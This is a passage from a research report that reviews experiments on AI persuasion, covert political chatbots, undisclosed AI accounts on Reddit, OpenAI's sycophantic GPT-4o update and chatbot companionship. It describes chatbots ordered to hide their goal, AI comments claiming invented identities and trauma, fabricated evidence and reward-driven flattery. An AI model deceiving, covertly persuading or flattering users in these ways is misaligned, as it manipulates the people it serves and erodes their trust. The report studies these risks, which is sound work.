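Restricting AI to accurate claims is a good start. In another experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Much of its success in promoting them had evidently depended on fabricated evidence.

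This appears to contradict the 2025 finding that made-up facts add nothing, but the topics may explain the difference. Inventing facts brings little benefit in an argument about a tax, because there are plenty of true ones on either side. Very few true facts are available to someone arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails. The inability to check claims would then matter most when the persuader is arguing for something false, as fraudsters usually are.

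For political arguments, the deciding experiment would repeat the contest with the debaters under two conditions. The first would keep the conversation as before. In the second, both AI and human persuaders could use only verified claims, and participants would have time and a search engine to check them. If AI's lead were 5 percentage points in the first condition and 4 in the second, most of it would come from being better informed. If the lead fell to 1 point in the second, most of it would come from claims that fail fact-checking.

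A simpler experiment would separate speed from length, which the contest changed together. The AI could send its usual 294-word messages after a 95-second wait, giving participants time to think about the previous message. If the wait alone removed much of the AI's lead, that would suggest people had been too rushed to think of objections.

Even verified claims can mislead if they all favour one side. Researchers could test for this by showing participants the best opposing case afterwards. If participants then abandon their new attitude, it depended partly on what the persuader had left out.

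No experiment has yet made these comparisons. On present evidence, better information explains most of AI's lead over human experts on ordinary political questions, and AI can be almost as persuasive when it is wrong because people can't check its claims.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

People may also resist better if they know what the other side is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that used the best strategy from the 2025 study. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when a label told them they were dealing with AI. The label probably failed because people already knew, since at least 98% of those who didn't see it said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot.

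A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. In this group, the effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants also thought of more counterarguments, so they had been able to resist all along but needed a reason to do so.

The warning may work only in some settings. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues also told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not make it detectably less persuasive. People probably become more suspicious when they learn that a political campaign has ordered its chatbot to hide its purpose than when they are told openly that a chatbot will argue with them.

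A sensible person would discount one-sided evidence from an advocate, so the result fits either reading. But it shows that AI's lead over human experts depends partly on what people know about their partner. Participants in the contest did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and nobody showed them the AI's instructions.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the political experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table covers only the people who returned, so its first column differs slightly from the earlier results.

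| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI effect was, but only just, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The difference between them had shrunk to 1.5 pp. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

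The fading seems to slow down with time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If attitudes kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, only about 1% would be left after five months:

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

In the later experiments, about 14% of the change remained after a longer wait. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and policies, but a small part of the change may last.

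The follow-up also gives no sign that AI rushes people into agreement. Psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought fade faster, so if AI worked this way, its effect would be expected to fade faster than that of human persuaders. At follow-up, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% for human persuaders, but the human figure is too uncertain to say that AI's influence lasts longer.

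The decay matters as much for harm as the original lead. A fraudster needs to persuade someone only until the money has moved, so victims aren't protected if the effect disappears within weeks. A political campaign needs the effect to last until people vote, and might have to repeat the conversation. Later conversations may not work as well as the first. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz experiments, AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not.

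### Text, strangers and paid volunteers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI only in writing. Speech would remove much of AI's speed advantage, because people can't take in 294 spoken words per second. People might also be more persuasive when others can hear or see them, although the researchers cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

The participants were paid volunteers who often took part several times. Outside a survey, many people would ignore a political chatbot or leave long before 14 minutes had passed. Other experts, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might also do better than debaters and canvassers.

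The rules slowed the human persuaders down too. They could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply, which kept them from secretly using AI but also from using the prepared answers a real campaign would give its staff.

Everyone in the contest was also talking to a stranger. Much real persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and their patients, where the listener already has reasons to trust what they hear. A debater with 54 words and no shared history had to earn that trust within a few minutes, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the target knows.

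## Persuasion outside the laboratory

In ordinary life nobody pays people to discuss politics with a chatbot, so an effect of 10 points among paid participants might almost vanish there. But many people already talk to chatbots about other things, which might give a persuader a chance to reach them.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue, without saying so, against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

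Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large in standard deviations and 21 times as large in percentage points. The ratios can differ because a small shift in opinion changes a two-way answer only when it moves someone past the point where they would switch answers.

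The covert effect may even have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin. But even at the top of the range, about 0.12, the covert chatbot would have had only a third of the open conversation's effect.

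Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The simplest explanation is that the policy rarely came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, and the covert chatbot then had no chance to argue. The average effect includes all these people. Suppose 5% of users raised the topic and found the hidden arguments as convincing as the open ones:

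0.05 × 21 pp ≈ 1 pp

On the other measure, the share would be 0.034 ÷ 0.36, or about 9%. So if between 5% and 10% of users had such a conversation, lack of exposure could explain the whole gap.

Persuasion may also be weaker when it is hidden. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side persuaded people, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. A chatbot that conceals its purpose has to stay fairly close to an ordinary informational conversation. It can't, for example, make dozens of claims about a tax to someone who asked for help with a household budget.

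Fading explains less of the difference. Some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time of the open conversation, so their effects may have faded. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and 40% of 21 percentage points is still more than 8.

People who have just been through an open attempt at persuasion can also guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may oblige. The covert group had no such hint. But a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on stated attitudes. Participants might also act to please a researcher, but that takes more effort than stating an attitude.

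It matters whether rare exposure or weak arguments did more to limit the covert chatbot's effect. If the topic hardly came up, a company could increase the effect by having its chatbot raise politics unprompted, but this would achieve little if hidden arguments are weak. Researchers could find out by asking every participant to discuss the policy, then randomly assigning the chatbot to argue openly with some and covertly with others. Comparing users of the covert chatbot who mentioned the policy with those who didn't would be easier but less reliable, because people who bring up economic policy differ from people who don't.

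Even a shift of 1 pp among 50 million users would amount to 500,000 people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on earlier experiments, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and notes that shifts of this size can matter in close races. But an opinion about an economic policy is probably easier to change than a vote, and only a company with a popular chatbot, or someone who has gained control of one, could shift opinion this way.

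### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

An ordinary political campaign has to find its own audience, and it can already buy advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by political advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

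The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used a result from an earlier experiment, in which the advertisement had an effect of 9.7 pp, and adjusted it to 5.9 pp to allow for differences between the two sets of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp. The direct comparison therefore covers only one issue.

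The chatbots also took up more of people's time. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68. At 240 words a minute, reading the chatbot's messages alone takes more than two and a half minutes, at least two and a half times as long as the advertisement, but the chatbots' effect was only about one and a half times as large. A campaign with three minutes of someone's attention could show several advertisements instead, although the third would presumably have less effect than the first.

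The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and did not include an advertisement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 pp, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, the best strategy in the large British study of 2025, did not make the models more persuasive overall. They made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. The link between information and persuasion may therefore be less general than the British results suggested.

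Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than those with fewer. Opinion changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as contacting a representative. The change in opinion may partly have led to the urging, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

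Everyone assigned to an advertisement or a chatbot in these experiments had already agreed to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the cost of finding an audience. In their own survey experiments, which used older models, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos. Roughly 5 percentage points of the effect remained after five weeks.

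They then recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways. They bought advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the resulting conversations cost $3.68 each. Offering people $1 to take part brought the cost down to $2.64. On Prolific, the paid research website, a conversation cost $2.39. To get the cost of one persuaded voter, they divided by the effect:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

For comparison, they priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. It costs about 5 cents per view. People pay less attention to such advertisements than to a video in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%:

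$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

This calculation made chatbots cheaper, at $48 to $74 compared with $100, but it assumes they keep 100% of their survey effect. The table shows the costs if both methods keep only the experts' figure of 14%.

| Method | Published estimate | If 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $48 | $341 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $53 | $377 |
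| Chatbot, through Meta unpaid | $74 | $526 |

The last column probably overstates the chatbots' cost, because people who choose to talk to one are attentive. The true cost should lie between the two columns. Still, if the experts' typical answer is right, the advertisement is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well the chatbot would work outside a survey.

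The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, which is one more supporter of a policy on college fees. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero. Changing an actual vote would cost far more by either method.

Finding enough people who will talk to a chatbot is a bigger obstacle than price. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade 5,500. The Meta advertisement also came from a university, and people may be less willing to chat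 with a political campaign.

### Why attention matters more than skill

The harm formula from the start of the report applies here in a shorter form:

people persuaded = people who see the offer × share who engage × effect on those who engage

For the Meta advertisement this gives about 4 people:

8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 4

A chatbot twice as persuasive would have persuaded 7 people. An impossibly good one that convinced everyone who talked to it would have persuaded 73. But if everyone who saw the advertisement had talked to the original chatbot, it would have persuaded more than 400. There is more room to increase the share of people who engage than the effect on each of them. For comparison, AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as champion debaters.

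*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, applies the same reasoning to chatbots and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part.

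Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further. Any campaign or intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts, so if this ability carried over to the real world, its effects should be visible, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against dramatic effects, which would be hard to hide, but a weak one against small effects, because opinion polls routinely miss by more than 1 percentage point and nobody would notice a covert shift of that size.

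Getting people's attention is also mainly a problem for outsiders, such as a campaign that has to pay for each conversation. A company whose chatbot people consult every day already has their attention, but it still needs a reason for them to talk about politics.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the attention problem by going to people who had asked for an argument. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed.

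After the experiment came to light, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 1,532 in *How Far Did They Go?*. For each post, the software had drafted 16 replies, and a language model had picked the one to publish. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from earlier posts.

The AI claimed an identity in 43% of comments and appealed to first-hand experience it did not have in 65%. From some accounts, it claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. Three quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as research or laws, and 93% contained disagreement or correction. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human replies make no claim to authority, but those studies covered different discussions.

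Jaidka and Ahmed also searched the AI's comments for cues that exploit mental shortcuts. For example, 44% of the comments used a vivid case in place of evidence that something is common. Jaidka and Ahmed list confirmation bias among the most frequent cues, but they found it in only 24% of comments, and four other cues were more common. More importantly, they did not count these cues in human comments. People often argue from anecdotes online, so it is unclear whether the AI exploited these shortcuts more than human commenters did.

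None of this measures whether the comments persuaded anyone. The accounts did earn deltas, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 each, so some users said their minds had been changed by comments that an AI had written. A delta doesn't show how far a user's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. Users of this forum are also unusually open to persuasion, or at least consider themselves to be.

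The experiment's ethical problems limit what anyone can learn from it. The users had not consented, the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed automation, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers' draft paper is no longer public. The released comments aren't labelled with the model or method that produced them, so other researchers can't check whether personal information made the AI more persuasive, and can't repeat the experiment without deceiving more people. Some users also asked how the researchers knew that the accounts they argued with belonged to humans and weren't someone else's bots.

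The experiment still shows that AI accounts with invented life stories could take part in a busy public debate for four months before the researchers revealed them.

### Deepfakes and the 2026 midterms

Predictions that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections assumed that voters would encounter the fakes, believe them and act on them. The fake phone message from President Biden before the New Hampshire primary shows that people could make and send such fakes. But even a complete count of fakes would not show how many voters encountered them, believed them or acted on them. Suppose 20,000 voters receive a fake call telling them to stay at home. If half of them listen, 5% of the listeners believe it, and half of those would otherwise have voted, the call prevents 250 votes. That could decide a local race but would make no visible difference to a national one. A fake that journalists expose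 within hours might reach many more people through the news, but nearly all of them would know it was fake.

By the 2026 midterm elections, some US campaigns were using AI to exchange text messages with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), they mostly hoped to hear from more people, but sometimes tried to persuade them. With the software, a campaign no longer needs a volunteer to answer each reply, but voters still have to choose to reply. To learn whether the texts change votes, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random group of voters and compare the two groups afterwards.

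### Warning people beforehand

Two trials from 2026 tested ways to protect people once they are in a conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, but a plain AI label did not help. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so people had not overlooked it. The results rule out any effect of the label larger than about 4 points.

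Disclosing the instructions seemed to help on all 60 policies. But participants learned the chatbot's position, its method and its orders to hide its goal together, so the trial cannot show which mattered. Participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign more harshly and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has a good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily, and a dishonest one could disclose false ones.

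*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that does not require the chatbot operator's cooperation. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read beforehand that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

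| Trial | What people saw | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 60 policies | AI label | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 60 policies | AI label and instructions | −6.8 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, housing | General warning | −1.8 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 political questions | General warning | −3.2 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 political questions | General warning and the chatbot's side | −3.5 points |

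The −3.2 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The absolute reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions moved by about 8 points without a warning, but dividing 2 by 8 doesn't give the percentage reduction, because the averages weight the topics differently.

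The 8 points may also include some change that the chatbot did not cause. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, with or without a conversation. The study had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so it could not measure this drift. If the drift was large, the warning removed more than half of the chatbot's real effect.

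Telling people which side the chatbot would take added almost nothing to the effect of the general warning. They apparently needed only a reminder that a chatbot can favor one side, which the plain AI label did not give them. The warning seems to have made them more careful, and it did not detectably reduce their trust in AI overall.

All participants read the warning only minutes before a chatbot argued with them. Someone who reads it once and then uses a covertly persuasive chatbot for two months may have forgotten it by the time economic policy comes up. The experiments also did not test whether people who had read the warning resisted misleading arguments more than sound ones. If they discounted both equally, the warning would protect them from propaganda but also make them slower to accept corrections.

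## Chatbots that flatter users and win their attachment

Political persuaders have to find an audience, but people return to a favourite chatbot on their own. The chatbot can then influence them without anyone intending it, whereas a romance scammer deliberately wins a victim's affection in order to steal. Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and people like agreement and sympathy, so this training can produce a chatbot that exploits those wishes. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them.

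### How training on ratings rewards flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first takes a model that can already produce text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

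The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. With only two signals, the calculation would look like this:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on user approval. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8.

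| Weight on approval | Score of frank reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Once the weight passes 25%, training makes the flattering reply more common, even though it is still the worse answer. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand vanity and nobody at the company wants flattery.

Users also rate replies too early, clicking thumbs-up within seconds when the business may take a year to fail. If they rated the replies after losing the money, they might favour the frank one, but by then the chatbot's developer would have finished training the model.

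People seem to reward flattery. In experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers better than those of a less sycophantic one. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. But they were less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

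The paper's suggestion that anyone can be susceptible goes further than its evidence, because an average effect in a broad sample could come from half of the participants. Participants' willingness to make up with someone was also only a stated intention. Still, the experiments show why a company can't rely on customers to complain about flattery, since the people misled by flattery were more satisfied.

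### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

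Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. In the simplified formula, w had become too large.

That was an early assessment, and OpenAI described no test that removed each change separately, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says such memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions and found wording in them that could have encouraged flattery.

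OpenAI's checks before the release had failed for a similar reason to the training. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Flattery is one of the things that make users like a model, so a trial like this can't catch it, and a company that picks the version its users prefer may be selecting for flattery a second time.

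Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that the company's specification for its models prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI had the right rule but trained a model that broke it. The company noticed within days, but this flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have lasted for months. Nobody has published a count of people harmed by the update.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

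*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 981 participants agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

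The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or an engaging, more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation, giving nine groups. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how history shaped modern technology.

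The table shows how the outcomes differed after four weeks, adjusted for people's starting scores. The last column gives the regression coefficient for daily time spent with the chatbot. A positive number means people who used it longer each day scored higher.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
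| Socialising with people (0–5) | none reported | +0.03, could be chance | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The differences between versions are tiny. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open conversation did (+0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

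The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The last column therefore shows a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, and the link between heavy use and loneliness does not establish that chatbots isolate people. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

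The apparent benefit of voice is uncertain too. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. But voice probably caused people to talk for longer. If longer conversations increase dependence, the adjustment hides some of the harm from voice.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. They did not measure dependence until participants had used ChatGPT for a week, so they would have missed attachment that formed in the first few days.

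The results give little support to the idea that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes an ordinary adult dependent. Average dependence was only 1.45 on the five-point scale at that first measurement. But participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. An average over 981 people can also be low even if a few are severely harmed.

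*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes later trials that adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seem more like a tool or more like a friend. In one trial, 1,506 British participants each had a single conversation, and another recruited 2,028 people for repeated conversations. The effects depended on how strongly the model sought a relationship and how much contact people had with it, which is another reason to be careful about using one average for all chatbots.

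### Evidence that companionship helps

Attachment to a chatbot may also help some people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after one conversation and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant designed for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard.

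In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, but the human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly beforehand. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness chatbot reported better emotional and general well-being than those without it. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. However, the wellness app was designed to improve well-being, and an ordinary chatbot may not have the same effect.

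If a companion chatbot comforts people about as well as a stranger and less well than a peer, then an AI system can evidently win attachment without matching a good human companion. It has other advantages, such as being available at any hour and not bringing up problems of its own. Whether the attachment harms anyone depends on what it replaces, since twenty minutes with a chatbot might take the place of twenty minutes of brooding alone or a phone call to a friend.

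### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts |
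| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first percentage represents a lot of people:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* makes the same calculation but describes the result as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI had only estimated how many people showed possible signs of an emergency, so the count could include someone in a manic state who was asking for help with a business plan. The three groups also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

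Many of the 560,000 may have had no such emergency. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose 400,000 users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and the software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else:

400,000 × 0.8 + 799,600,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 320,000 + 240,000 = 560,000

More than four in ten of the flagged users would then be false alarms, while the software would have missed another 80,000 people.

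Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million people, some will have psychosis or suicidal thoughts in any week, whatever software they use. People in distress may also use a chatbot more because they can't sleep or have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI's figures have no control group to separate these explanations.

A chatbot can still worsen an illness it didn't cause. A sycophantic model that agrees with someone's delusions could do serious damage. If this happened to 1% of the 560,000, it would affect 5,600 people in a week. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether the real share is zero, 1% or much higher.

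OpenAI also trained a new version of GPT-5 to respond better in difficult conversations, where clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of replies to people who seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, the new version met OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Training can therefore reduce this behaviour as well as create it. But these tests graded the model's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users felt any better. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

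### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The figure is low partly because free users could no longer choose the model.

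The protesters organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as using it for work. About 6% did both.

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covered roughly 57,000 posts. About 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 11% concerned organising the protest. Some of the anger was therefore at a company for taking away something people had chosen, which would upset users of any product. Both analyses cover only people who cared enough to post.

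Still, the attachment is good evidence for the claim about human weak points. GPT-4o was far from general competence, and its users wanted it instead of a newer model, so they can't have valued it mainly for its ability. Many called its successors cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the models clinically and concluded that their empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to some other change in style, or to the loss of something familiar.

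Losing an AI companion can distress users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 occasions on which a company changed or closed an AI companion, including the first removal of GPT-4o. The study used software to measure the emotions expressed on related Reddit forums before and after each change. Posts immediately expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling, especially when the change cut off most of the relationship.

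The way Do and colleagues chose the 30 cases probably makes these effects look larger. They included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, unless people had lost access completely. The researchers also measured whole forums rather than individuals, so the average post could become more distressed just because distressed people started posting and contented ones stopped.

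People grieve for pets and television characters too, so grief over a chatbot doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful. But attachment can make a harmful chatbot harder to fix. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found large differences between Japanese-speaking and English-speaking users' reactions. It warns that attached users may see even a safety change as the removal of a close companion, and recommends making changes gradually and keeping both models available for a time. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people beforehand reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached.

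### Young people and AI companions

Using AI as a companion is now common, at least among young people. Gallup and researchers at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, with a sample of 15,925 according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Исследование* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% had also turned to AI for emotional or social purposes, according to a survey reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

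About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 26% must have had such a friendship and also used an AI companion:

33% + 93% − 100% = 26%

So at least about four in five companion users had a close friend they saw in person. Most also seem to have been fairly unimpressed with their AI relationship. In most countries, more users rated it medium than high or low, although almost half of Australian users rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland.

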